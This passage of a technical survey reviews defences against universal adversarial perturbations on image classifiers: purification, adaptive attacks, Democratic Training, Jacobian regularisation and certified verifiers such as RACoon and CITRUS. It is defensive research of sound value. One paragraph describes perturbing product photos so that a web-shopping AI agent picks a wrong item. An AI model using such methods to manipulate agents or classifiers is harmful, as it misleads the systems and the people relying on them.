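The two norm-based methods barely raised accuracy. Feature regeneration almost always kept the attacker from getting the chosen label, but the classifier was wrong on more than half of the images. Feature regeneration and DensePure would look equally good if judged only by the targeted success rate.

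Relative to clean accuracy, the 46.8% is also far below what Borkar and colleagues measured. Their tests used untargeted patterns on ImageNet, while the 2025 experiments used targeted patterns and also covered sign-language photographs and satellite images. Feature regeneration may transfer poorly to such data or to stronger attacks.

DensePure's row probably covers different networks from the others. The seven undefended networks had an average clean accuracy of about 83%. A 12.1-point loss would leave about 71%, and a universal perturbation is unlikely to raise that to 80.2%. The figures fit the CIFAR-10 network alone, whose clean accuracy would fall from 93% to about 81%. If the row covers only that network, DensePure removed nearly all of the attack's effect, but its 80.2% is not comparable with the 46.8% for feature regeneration.

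TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against resistance to attack, had almost the same results as DensePure. It had 81.6% accuracy under attack, a targeted success rate of 2.2% and an 11-point loss of clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy and accuracy under attack show the same mismatch as DensePure's, so both sets of results may well come from the same network. The main difference would then be when the defender needs the most computation, since TRADES needs long training, while DensePure needs several runs of a diffusion model for every image.

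### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of the results so far come from attacks computed without accounting for the defence. Guo and colleagues hid the transformation from the attacker. Akhtar and colleagues recommended keeping the rectifying network secret. They acknowledged that anyone who had it could attack it and the classifier as one system, but expected the detector to catch the stronger patterns this would require. The 2025 comparison reports adaptive attacks only for its own method, Democratic Training, which retrains the classifier.

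Borkar and colleagues ran the missing test on CaffeNet by giving the 2017 attack access to the rectifying network's gradients. The attack reached a fooling ratio of 87%, compared with about 90% for the undefended classifier. The rectifying network had learned to remove one family of patterns, and the attacker found others that it did not remove. The attack did not have to evade the detector, so the test does not show how much the detector would have helped.

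Feature regeneration did better in the same test, with a fooling ratio of 42%. To get this result, Borkar and colleagues had trained the added networks further on patterns computed against the defence itself, which resembles adversarial training. A shorter attack would have understated the fooling ratio, which was 18% after one pass through the attacker's images, 29% after ten, 41% after a hundred and 42% after six hundred.

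Detection has a similar weakness. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) suggests that regularities in perturbations could help to detect them, but notes that many universal perturbations have little in common. A detector that recognises some of them may therefore miss others. In *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations*, Goel (2022) used statistical decision theory to design a detector for targeted patterns, and it outperformed earlier detectors. Goel then constructed patterns to evade this detector, and they did so while still pushing most images into the target class.

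The most recent comparison of informed and uninformed attackers, in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used a different kind of system, an AI agent that looks at a picture of a web shop and chooses one of five products. The attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64 brightness levels to make the agent choose it. The perturbations were large, and they were not universal because each was specific to one page.

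| Defence | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker informed | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% | 3.0 points |
| Added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% | 3.4 points |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% | 3.0 points |
| The same purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% | 5.3 points |

The accuracy figures come from 60 attacked pages and have a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Lin and colleagues measured the loss of clean accuracy on 200 unaltered pages, with margins of about two to four points. The simple filters lost most of their value once the attacker took them into account. The stronger diffusion purifier kept nearly all of its accuracy, but Lin and colleagues treat the results for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds because gradients are harder to compute through the denoising steps.

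*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains part of this difference. The usual shortcut of computing gradients as though the defence had left the image unchanged works well for JPEG and smoothing filters, which barely alter it. Diffusion models change even clean images substantially, so the shortcut gives misleading gradients.

### How re-tests lowered the figures for diffusion

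Early diffusion purifiers looked stronger than they were because the shortcut failed. DiffPure, the best-known one, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under per-image attack at ε = 8. Its inventors had computed gradients through the whole purification, but with a numerical method that saves memory and loses some precision. Lee and Kim instead computed them directly through a version with fewer denoising steps. Under the same type of PGD attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with the original gradients and 46.8% with theirs. For GDMP, another diffusion purifier, they measured 24.1%, compared with 75.6% under the shortcut attack. DISCO, a non-diffusion purifier, fell from 47.2% to zero.

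Liu and Wei went further and removed the randomness by using the same random noise to compute the attack and to test it. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 purifier fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, at ε = 4, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They regard the lower figures as the true measure of resistance and attribute the difference to attacks that failed to find effective perturbations.

A real attacker would not usually know which random noise the defender will draw, so the lower figures apply to a stronger attacker than most defenders will face. They still help show how much of the resistance depends on hidden randomness.

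These tests all used per-image perturbations, and the strongest of those do at least as much damage as any universal perturbation of the same size. If Lee and Kim's attack was close to the worst case, DiffPure would keep at least about 47% accuracy under any universal attack at ε = 8, and possibly much more. However, purification does not reliably erase universal patterns. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a universal pattern that people can add to photographs to stop AI tools from editing them, and the pattern remained highly effective after diffusion purification. Disrupting an image editor is a different task from fooling a classifier, so this result is only suggestive.

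### Randomness, cost and robust training

Guo and colleagues argued that randomness makes an attack harder because the perturbation has to work on every version of the image. This argument is weaker for universal perturbations because attackers already average gradients over thousands of images to make them.

Averaging has limits when the randomness is as strong as in diffusion. Liu and Wei compared averaged gradients with the ideal gradients for the noise the defender actually used, and found a correlation of only 0.17. They expect averaging over many more draws to lower accuracy further. Goel tested several random schemes against patterns that took the detector into account, and randomised smoothing gave the best protection. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and can also provide mathematical guarantees.

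Attacks on diffusion purifiers also need a lot of computing. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports one experiment that took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors, mostly to train a network that imitated the purifier and generate its training data. A later, successful attack used two high-end processors for two days. This much computing may deter someone who needs a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation takes more computing than a perturbation for a single image because the calculation has to cover many images, but the attacker does it only once and can then reuse the pattern indefinitely.

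Purification adds computing time for every image. Lin and colleagues needed 45.6 seconds to clean one web page once with the original 200-step purifier. A four-step version took 1.05 seconds and protected the agent about equally well against attackers who did not know about it. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call existing diffusion purifiers impractically slow and blame low noise levels for their limited resistance. Their method uses more noise and gradually corrects the image to keep it close to the original.

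Defenders can also combine cleaning with robust training, so that the classifier resists whatever the cleaning leaves behind. The measured gains are small so far. For example, feature denoising adds smoothing steps inside an adversarially trained network. Borkar and colleagues measured 64.1% accuracy for a ResNet-152 with feature denoising and 63.5% for one with adversarial training alone, under universal attacks designed to account for the defence.

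In the same test, feature regeneration kept accuracy at 73.1%, compared with 79% on clean images. Borkar and colleagues had trained it on patterns computed against the defence, as they had on CaffeNet. They list 72.7% for shared adversarial training, but that figure comes from experiments by Mummadi and colleagues on 200 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

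## Can a classifier be hardened without computing any universal perturbation?

Two methods partly harden a classifier without computing any universal perturbation. Democratic Training fine-tunes a finished network on a small share of its training images, each altered separately. Across seven networks, it cut the average targeted success rate of existing universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%, but new ones computed against six of the fine-tuned networks raised the rate to 23.6%. Jacobian regularisation penalises a network during training if its class scores react strongly to small pixel changes. On small greyscale images, it more than doubled accuracy under universal attack, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point on one dataset and nearly twelve on another.

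### What layer entropy measures

Bing Sun, Jun Sun and Wei Zhao, who introduced the first method in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied how a universal perturbation changes the balance between neurons inside a network. Each neuron in a layer produces one output. They convert these outputs into shares that add up to 1, using the same step that turns class scores into probabilities, and compute the layer's entropy:

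H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares. Entropy is highest when all neurons have equal shares and approaches zero as one neuron takes nearly everything. A layer of four neurons might respond like this:

| Image | Outputs | Shares | Entropy | Equally active neurons with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 37%, 37%, 13%, 13% | 1.28 | 3.6 |
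| With the pattern | 5, 2, 1, 1 | 92%, 5%, 2%, 2% | 0.36 | 1.4 |

The pattern raises only one output, from 2 to 5, but that neuron now dominates the layer. The last column is e^H, which would be 4 if all four neurons were equally active.

Sun and colleagues gave each network clean images, the same images with a targeted universal perturbation, and the perturbation alone. In shallow layers, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In middle layers, some perturbed images had lower entropy than clean ones, and in deep layers the entropy of the two groups differed clearly. The perturbation alone had very low entropy in deep layers, and the entropy of the perturbed images was close to it. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that the image behaves like noise relative to the perturbation.

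In the last pooling layer of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 outputs, entropy was 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for perturbed ones. This is equivalent to a drop from about 1,200 equally active neurons to about 280, by the measure in the last column of the table.

### Fine-tuning on low-entropy images

Democratic Training imitates this effect on individual images and teaches the network to classify them correctly anyway. It needs at most 5% of the training images and repeats the following steps for each batch:

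1. Start with the clean images and compute how the entropy of a deep layer changes with each pixel value.
2. Move every pixel value by ε/4 in the direction that lowers the entropy, and clip the total change to the budget.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower a weighted average of the loss on the altered images and the loss on the clean ones.

This is adversarial training with an attack that searches for changes that let a few neurons dominate, rather than changes that raise the loss, as PGD does. Altering an image requires neither its label nor knowledge of which class an attacker might choose. Repairing a network took between 7 and 36 minutes on one graphics card, whereas computing a single pattern with the 2017 algorithm took more than 40 minutes.

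Lowering the entropy does not necessarily fool the network, because strengthening the features of the correct class would also lower it. Training on an image changed in that way would teach the network little. The attack used in this training is therefore probably weaker than PGD at the same budget, which may help explain why clean accuracy fell by only about two points on average.

### Results against existing patterns

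Sun and colleagues computed eight universal perturbations, with randomly chosen target classes, for each of seven networks. Three classified ImageNet photographs, and the others classified sign-language letters, everyday objects (Caltech101), satellite images (EuroSAT) and CIFAR-10 pictures. After the repair, average accuracy under universal attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, and the targeted success rate fell to 2.8%.

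They tried four other attacks on six of the networks. sPGD is the gradient attack of Mummadi and colleagues, GAP trains a generator, and SGA combines gradients to help it escape poor local optima. LaVAN concentrates its change in a visible patch covering 2% of the image.

| Attack | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Targeted success before | Targeted success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
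| sPGD | 27.3% | 73.4% | 49.7% | 0.9% |
| LaVAN | 23.2% | 68.5% | 60.1% | 1.4% |
| GAP | 17.2% | 71.3% | 63.2% | 2.5% |
| SGA | 11.9% | 66.2% | 79.0% | 2.9% |

Larger perturbations reduced accuracy more. A ResNet-50 repaired with a budget of ε = 10 had 61.7% accuracy under perturbations of that size, but only 36.4% at ε = 15.

The defence also worked less well against untargeted patterns. It cut their average fooling ratio from 90.7% to 30.0%, but on VGG-19 they still changed 55.9% of labels after the repair. The researchers found no clear difference in the entropy of VGG-19's layers between clean images and images with an untargeted pattern, which leaves a defence built around low entropy with less signal to use.

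### New patterns against the repaired networks

For all of these results, the researchers computed patterns on the original networks, repaired the networks and then tested the same patterns again. The headline figures therefore show that the repair disables existing patterns, which is useful to someone who downloads a public network and fears patterns made for it. They do not show how well the repaired network resists an attacker who knows its new weights, even though the paper assumes an attacker with full access to the model.

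An appendix to the paper reports the missing test for six of the networks. Sun and colleagues ran their main attack again on the repaired weights, with the same settings and target classes. In this table, "old" patterns come from the original network and "new" ones from the repaired network:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, repaired, old patterns | Accuracy, repaired, new patterns | Targeted success, repaired, old patterns | Targeted success, repaired, new patterns |
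|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.4% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 6.7% | 43.1% | 34.4% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 19.5% | 54.9% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 3.5% | 89.4% | 65.5% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 5.9% | 71.5% | 38.5% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT | 23.6% | 78.6% | 55.9% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
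| Average | 12.1% | 66.5% | 48.6% | 2.6% | 23.6% |

The repair still makes accuracy under attack four times as high as before. But new patterns lower the repaired networks' accuracy by about 30 points from roughly 79% on clean images, while old ones lower it by about 12. By the break-even calculation used for PGD training, the repaired networks make fewer errors than the originals if more than about 6% of images carry a pattern. The 48.6% accuracy under new patterns is an upper bound, because most of the networks faced only one kind of new attack. The CIFAR-10 network, which had one of the best headline results, was not in this test.

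Sun and colleagues also designed an attack to keep the entropy normal. On the original ResNet-50, one version had an entropy of 7.07, almost the same as for clean images, and still pushed 75.9% of images into the target class. Universal perturbations often lower the entropy, but an attack can succeed without doing so.

The repaired ResNet-50 reduced the success of these patterns to 0.1% or less, but the patterns were almost certainly computed on the original network. With the entropy term switched off, this attack is the same as the main one, which reached 11.5% success when computed on the repaired network but only 0.1% in the entropy experiment. The result is therefore doubtful evidence for the paper's claim that informed attackers cannot get past the defence. An attack that both controls the entropy and uses the repaired weights remains untested.

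Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Democratic Training. The attack in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* would be a natural test, because it computes a pattern against many versions of a network's weights instead of one fixed set. Fine-tuning changes the weights only moderately, so a pattern computed this way might still fool the fine-tuned network even if ordinary patterns no longer do.

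### Why adversarial fine-tuning did worse

The paper compares Democratic Training with fine-tuning on PGD perturbations, using the same number of clean images and attack steps. The defender had an unrealistic advantage both in the targeted version and when fine-tuning on ten ready-made universal patterns, because it knew the attacker's target class in advance.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy under universal attack | Targeted success rate | Change in clean accuracy |
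|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD | 29.5% | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| Targeted PGD, known target | 46.4% | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
| Ten universal patterns, known target | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0.0 points |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 points |
| Democratic Training, old patterns | 66.5% | 2.6% | −2.2 points |

The 29.5% looks inconsistent with the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, which kept more than 80% accuracy under universal attack. Mummadi and colleagues also started from normally trained networks and made them highly resistant with per-image PGD, so the starting point alone does not explain the difference, but they trained on the full dataset.

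A network trained on 5% of the images can learn to resist perturbations of those images but not of others. Caltech101 has about 9,000 images in 101 categories, so 5% of its training set is at most four or five per category on average. The short training also leaves the weights little time to adapt. Three of the six networks were ImageNet classifiers, and if they were trained with the usual budget of 10, they also faced the problem of large per-image budgets on ImageNet.

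Sun and colleagues attribute their advantage to low-entropy images, which they say guide the repair better. That may be true when data and time are limited. A weaker attack produces easier training images, which the network can learn from while losing less clean accuracy. The comparison does not show that Democratic Training would beat full adversarial training.

The TRADES figures probably come from the CIFAR-10 network alone. If so, Democratic Training did better on that network on both measures against old patterns, with 86.0% accuracy and a loss of three points. The clean accuracy of TRADES would have been about 82%, however, so it would have lost almost nothing further under attack.

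### Why a small Jacobian limits every pattern

The Jacobian of a whole network, J(x), lists how fast each class score changes with each pixel value of image x. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, it has 7,840 entries. A small pattern δ changes the scores by approximately J(x)δ, and the size of this change has a limit:

‖J(x)δ‖ ≤ ‖J(x)‖ × ‖δ‖

Here ‖J(x)‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the other two norms are Euclidean lengths. Because δ is the same for every image, averaging the squares gives

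average of ‖J(x)δ‖² ≤ (average of ‖J(x)‖²) × ‖δ‖²

If the average on the right-hand side is small, no fixed pattern of that length can change the scores much on most images, whatever algorithm produced it. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives upper bounds of this kind and reports that the penalty made networks up to four times as robust.

Suppose ε is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 38 brightness levels. On an image with 784 pixels, the pattern's length is at most 0.15 × 28 = 4.2, so the gap between two class scores can change by at most √2 × 4.2 × ‖J(x)‖. If the Jacobian norm is 1, this limit is 5.9, and an image whose true class leads by 6 keeps its label. Doubling the norm raises the limit to 11.9, so a lead of 6 no longer guarantees that the label stays the same.

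This reasoning treats the network as linear around each image, which becomes doubtful for changes as large as 38 levels. The Jacobian is also a poor measure of robustness without the leads between classes. Dividing all scores by ten would shrink both the Jacobian and the leads tenfold, leaving every label as easy to change as before. Ordinary training discourages such scaling, because smaller scores make correct predictions less confident and so raise the cross-entropy loss.

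The training loss adds the average squared norm to the usual loss:

cross-entropy + (λ/2) × average of ‖J(x)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the full Jacobian takes one gradient for every class, but *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a shortcut that uses the gradient of a random mixture of the scores. A single mixture per training step is enough to keep the norm down. The shortcut comes from *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), which found that the penalty increased resistance to random noise and per-image attacks and could strengthen adversarial training.

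The penalty, like Democratic Training, can also harden a network that has already been trained. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied the penalty in a second phase after ordinary training, but tested the network only against per-image attacks.

### An uneven price in clean accuracy

In *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues combined the penalty with ensembles, which average the scores of several networks. They trained LeNet on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They computed universal perturbations from 50 random seeds and kept the most harmful. Accuracy under attack is the average over four budgets from 0.10 to 0.25, or about 26 to 64 brightness levels.

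| Training | MNIST: clean | MNIST: universal attack | Fashion-MNIST: clean | Fashion-MNIST: universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 31.9% | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 31.2% |
| Ensemble | 98.1% | 42.8% | 91.2% | 12.7% |
| Both | 97.8% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 43.2% |

The penalty alone raises overall accuracy on MNIST if more than about 2% of images carry the pattern, and on Fashion-MNIST if more than 38% do. Co and colleagues chose the penalty's strength to maximise the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a defender who cares more about clean images could use a weaker one. Their figures show that the penalty alone lowers clean accuracy on both datasets, although they write that a small penalty improves it.

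The theory behind the ensembles assumes that the entries of the different networks' Jacobians are independent random numbers with mean μ and variance σ². Averaging M networks then lowers the expected squared entry from σ² + μ² to σ²/M + μ², but leaves μ, the part the networks have in common, unchanged. This common part is probably large, because an ensemble of nine networks without the penalty raised accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST by only 0.6 points, and universal perturbations often transfer between networks.

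Researchers have since looked for a better norm to penalise. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) shows that, for attacks with a limit on each pixel value, the sum of the Jacobian's absolute entries gives an approximate upper bound on the loss under attack. The Frobenius norm suits attacks with a limit on Euclidean length. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the two-to-infinity norm, the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which corresponds to the most sensitive class score. This penalty outperformed the Frobenius, spectral and infinity norms even when training updated it only once every several steps, which added almost no computing time.

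*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) also uses entropy, but measures it in the predicted probabilities rather than in a hidden layer. It reports that networks often misclassify per-image adversarial examples with high confidence, and uses this pattern to correct images after the network is deployed. High confidence alone does not show that an image is adversarial, since networks also classify many clean images correctly with high confidence.

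## What can be proved about resistance?

A proof can show that no universal perturbation within a budget lowers a classifier's accuracy below a certain level, but the levels proved so far are modest. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the best proofs specific to universal perturbations guarantee about 40% accuracy, for networks that classify only 49% to 63% of clean images correctly. Current tools can prove almost nothing about the best adversarially trained networks, although these kept 86% to 95% accuracy under the universal attacks researchers tried.

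### What an attack leaves open

A failed attack shows only that the patterns it tried do little harm. At ε = 8 there are 17³⁰⁷² possible patterns for a CIFAR-10 picture, and a 200-step search tries 200. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) raised this objection to the earlier defences, all of which relied on tests with particular attacks.

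Tests and proofs approach the true worst case from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack tried

Verifiers are programs that search for such proofs. A complete verifier settles every case given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier is faster and its proofs are also correct, but it may fail to prove some true statements.

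### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to account for every perturbation at once. It replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and calculates, layer by layer, which values the neurons can take.

Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is lowest when a is low and b is high, and highest in the opposite case:

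lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5

highest: 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

The output therefore lies in [0.5, 1.1], whatever the perturbation. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so an interval of [−0.2, 0.6] would become [0, 0.6]. At the last layer, the image is certified if the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

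The method is fast, but its bounds are loose because it ignores the fact that different neurons depend on the same pixels. Suppose the true class has score 2a − b and the only other class has score a. The true class leads by a − b, which is always at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the classifier is never wrong. But the method computes the interval [0.5, 1.1] for the true class and [0.4, 0.6] for the other, which gives a lower bound on the lead of only 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This bound combines a = 0.4 in the first score with a = 0.6 in the second, which is impossible. Errors of this kind build up over the layers. Verifiers that describe each neuron by linear functions of the pixels, instead of two numbers, avoid some of these errors.

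Certified training computes its loss from the interval bounds. It takes the cross-entropy with the lowest score the bounds allow for the true class and the highest scores they allow for the others, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. PGD training minimises a lower bound, since PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Training on the full intervals lowers clean accuracy a lot, so newer methods limit where the intervals apply. SABR runs an attack first and computes intervals only for a small box around the perturbation it finds. TAPS uses intervals in the first part of the network and PGD in the rest. Neither loss is a true upper bound, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

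Tighter bounds do not necessarily make better training losses. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training with tighter linear bounds consistently does worse than training with crude interval bounds, and they cite earlier work that attributes this to a harder optimisation problem.

### Two images that no single pattern can break

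Proofs about one image at a time also hold for universal perturbations, but they can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the pattern consists of a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the true class leads by

0.5 + δ on image A

0.5 − δ on image B

An attacker who can choose a different perturbation δ for each image breaks image A with δ = −1 and image B with δ = 1, so per-image certification can't certify either image. But A fails only if δ is below −0.5, and B only if δ is above 0.5. No single δ breaks both, so accuracy under universal attack is at least 50%.

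Zeng and colleagues built the first verifier to use this. For every image, it computes a lower bound on the true class's lead that is linear in the shared pattern δ. It then gives each image a yes-or-no variable for whether it is still classified correctly, and searches for the δ that leaves the fewest images correct. The number of these variables depends on the number of images and classes, not on the size of the network, which keeps the search manageable.

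Two later verifiers, RaVeN and RACoon, give more precise results. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, designed RACoon to adjust the linear bounds for several images together. A ReLU's output is at least α times its input for any α from 0 to 1, so a verifier can choose any α in that range. The best α for one image may not be the best for proving that two images share no harmful pattern.

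RACoon gives the images weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on that add up to 1, and looks for values of λ and α that make this quantity positive:

Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε × Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢsᵢⱼ|

Here aᵢ is the lower bound on image i's lead with no pattern, and sᵢⱼ is the slope of that bound with respect to pixel value j. If the result is positive, at least one of the images is still classified correctly under every allowed pattern. In the example, both leads start at 0.5 and the slopes are 1 and −1. With equal weights, the slopes cancel and the result is 0.5, which proves that no δ causes both images to be misclassified.

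Trying every group of images would take too long. RACoon therefore drops the images that it can certify individually, picks up to about ten of those that came closest, and refines the bounds for small groups of them. These are some of Banerjee and Singh's results on CIFAR-10, as certified accuracy under universal attack:

| Network's training | ε | Per-image verifier | Zeng and colleagues' method | RACoon |
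|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| PGD | 3 | 21% | 26% | 29% |
| Interval bounds, medium network | 3 | 46% | 50% | 71% |
| Interval bounds, small network | 6 | 17% | 17% | 39% |
| DiffAI, another form of certified training | 8 | 16% | 20% | 30% |

Each figure is an average over ten random sets of ten images, so it could differ from the value for the whole dataset by several points. The ranking is more reliable, because Banerjee and Singh proved that RACoon is always at least as precise as the earlier method. RACoon took 6 to 12 seconds per set, compared with 2 to 4 for the earlier method. None of these verifiers can handle ImageNet networks.

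Certifying a sample of images leaves open how the network does on the rest. Zeng and colleagues proved that, with confidence 1 − ξ, accuracy over all images is at least the certified accuracy on n random images minus t, where t solves

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ)

At 90% confidence, t is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. For one ordinarily trained MNIST network at ε = 6, a sample of 1,000 images guaranteed an accuracy of at least 84.73%.

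A result in complexity theory also suggests that resistance will be hard to prove. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied a related attack, in which someone overwrites a fixed patch of the image with values from a finite list to make every image get the same chosen label. Deciding whether such a patch exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level above per-image certification in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of computational problems by difficulty. Unless part of that hierarchy collapses, which few computer scientists expect, no procedure that makes a polynomial number of calls to a per-image verifier can settle every case. The result concerns the hardest cases and a patch that must work on all images, so incomplete methods could still be useful.

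### Training on other images' perturbations

CITRUS, which Changming Xu and Gagandeep Singh introduced in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, is the first certified training method for universal perturbations. It starts from the idea that a pattern which harms only one image is not much of a universal threat. Xu and Singh call a pattern k-common if it makes the classifier err on at least k images. Let R_k be the average loss when each image meets the k-common pattern that is worst for it, and let K be the number of images that the worst universal pattern breaks. Then

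universal risk ≤ R_K ≤ R_(K−1) ≤ … ≤ R₂ ≤ R₁

The first inequality holds because the worst universal pattern is itself K-common. The others hold because lowering k only adds patterns to choose from. Here is an example with two classes, so that a loss above 0.69 means an error:

| | Loss under p | Loss under q | Loss under r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Image B | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
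| Image C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Pattern p breaks two images, while q and r break one each. The universal risk is 1.03, and R₂ is the same because p is the only 2-common pattern. R₁ averages the worst loss for each image (2.0, 1.5 and 1.8), which gives 1.77. A defender who minimises R₁ also works to resist q and r, which may reduce clean accuracy.

CITRUS aims at R₂. Finding all the 2-common patterns would take too much computation, so for each image it uses patterns that harm the other images in the batch:

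1. Take a batch of five images and run a 20-step attack on each to find a perturbation that harms it.
2. Add to every image, one at a time, the four perturbations found for the others.
3. Around each of the 20 resulting images, draw a small box in which every pixel value can move by up to τ, and compute interval bounds for it.
4. Add up the interval losses and update the weights.

The attack in step 1 has a budget of only ε − τ, so the boxes stay within ε.

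The chain of inequalities is a theorem, but several steps between it and the training loss are approximations. R₂ is an upper bound only if the worst universal pattern breaks at least two images, which is a mild condition. Replacing the 2-common patterns with those that harm other images is valid only if patterns that cause an error always have a higher loss than patterns that don't. Robey and colleagues' example with 1,000 classes showed that cross-entropy does not guarantee this. A batch of five also misses patterns that harm one image in the batch and another outside it. Step 3 probably has the largest gap, because a small box around one perturbation covers only a fraction of the patterns that harm an image. Interval bounds are valid within each box, but the total loss is no longer a proven upper bound. As with SABR, the final certificates come from a separate verifier and do not depend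 on the training loss.

The most important choice was to leave out the box around each image's own perturbation. When Xu and Singh put it back, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, and certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. The box accounted for most of the training loss, so the network trained with it mainly learned to resist per-image perturbations.

### Certified accuracy by training method

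Xu and Singh used a version of the relational verifiers described above to certify networks from seven training methods. TinyImageNet, which Metzen and colleagues also used, has 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2: clean | CIFAR-10, ε = 2: certified | CIFAR-10, ε = 8: clean | CIFAR-10, ε = 8: certified | TinyImageNet, ε = 1: clean | TinyImageNet, ε = 1: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
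| Interval bounds | 66.84% | 59.41% | 48.94% | 39.05% | 25.92% | 18.50% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 65.38% | 52.38% | 41.57% | 28.85% | 21.53% |
| TAPS | 79.76% | 66.62% | 52.82% | 40.90% | 28.98% | 24.71% |
| CITRUS | 83.45% | 66.98% | 63.12% | 39.88% | 35.62% | 26.27% |
| PGD, per image | – | – | 87.25% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Universal adversarial training | – | – | 94.28% | 0.87% | – | – |
| Class-wise universal training | – | – | 94.91% | 1.51% | – | – |

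CITRUS's main advantage is clean accuracy. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was more than ten points above that of the other certified methods, but its certified accuracy was 1.7 points below SABR's. At ε = 2, its certified accuracy was 0.36 points above TAPS's, a lead too small to mean much with 10,000 test images. On TinyImageNet, CITRUS was ahead in both clean and certified accuracy. Training it for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 took 1,185 minutes, compared with about 238 for SABR. Verifying one network on the whole CIFAR-10 test set took another 11 hours.

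For each set of five images, the verifier bounds how many a single pattern can break, and Xu and Singh average the results over the test set. This gives a valid lower bound on accuracy when one pattern is applied to all 10,000 images. If no pattern breaks more than two images in one set or more than three in another, no pattern can break more than five of the ten. But the certificate allows for an attacker who uses a new pattern for every five images. Such an attacker is much stronger than a universal one, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably higher than the certified accuracy. The verifier is also incomplete, which lowers the certified accuracy further.

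### A low certificate is not an attack

Benz and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy under universal attack for a network with class-wise training. The certified accuracy for this kind of training is 1.51%, which means only that the verifier could prove very few images safe. If both figures describe the same network, its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between them.

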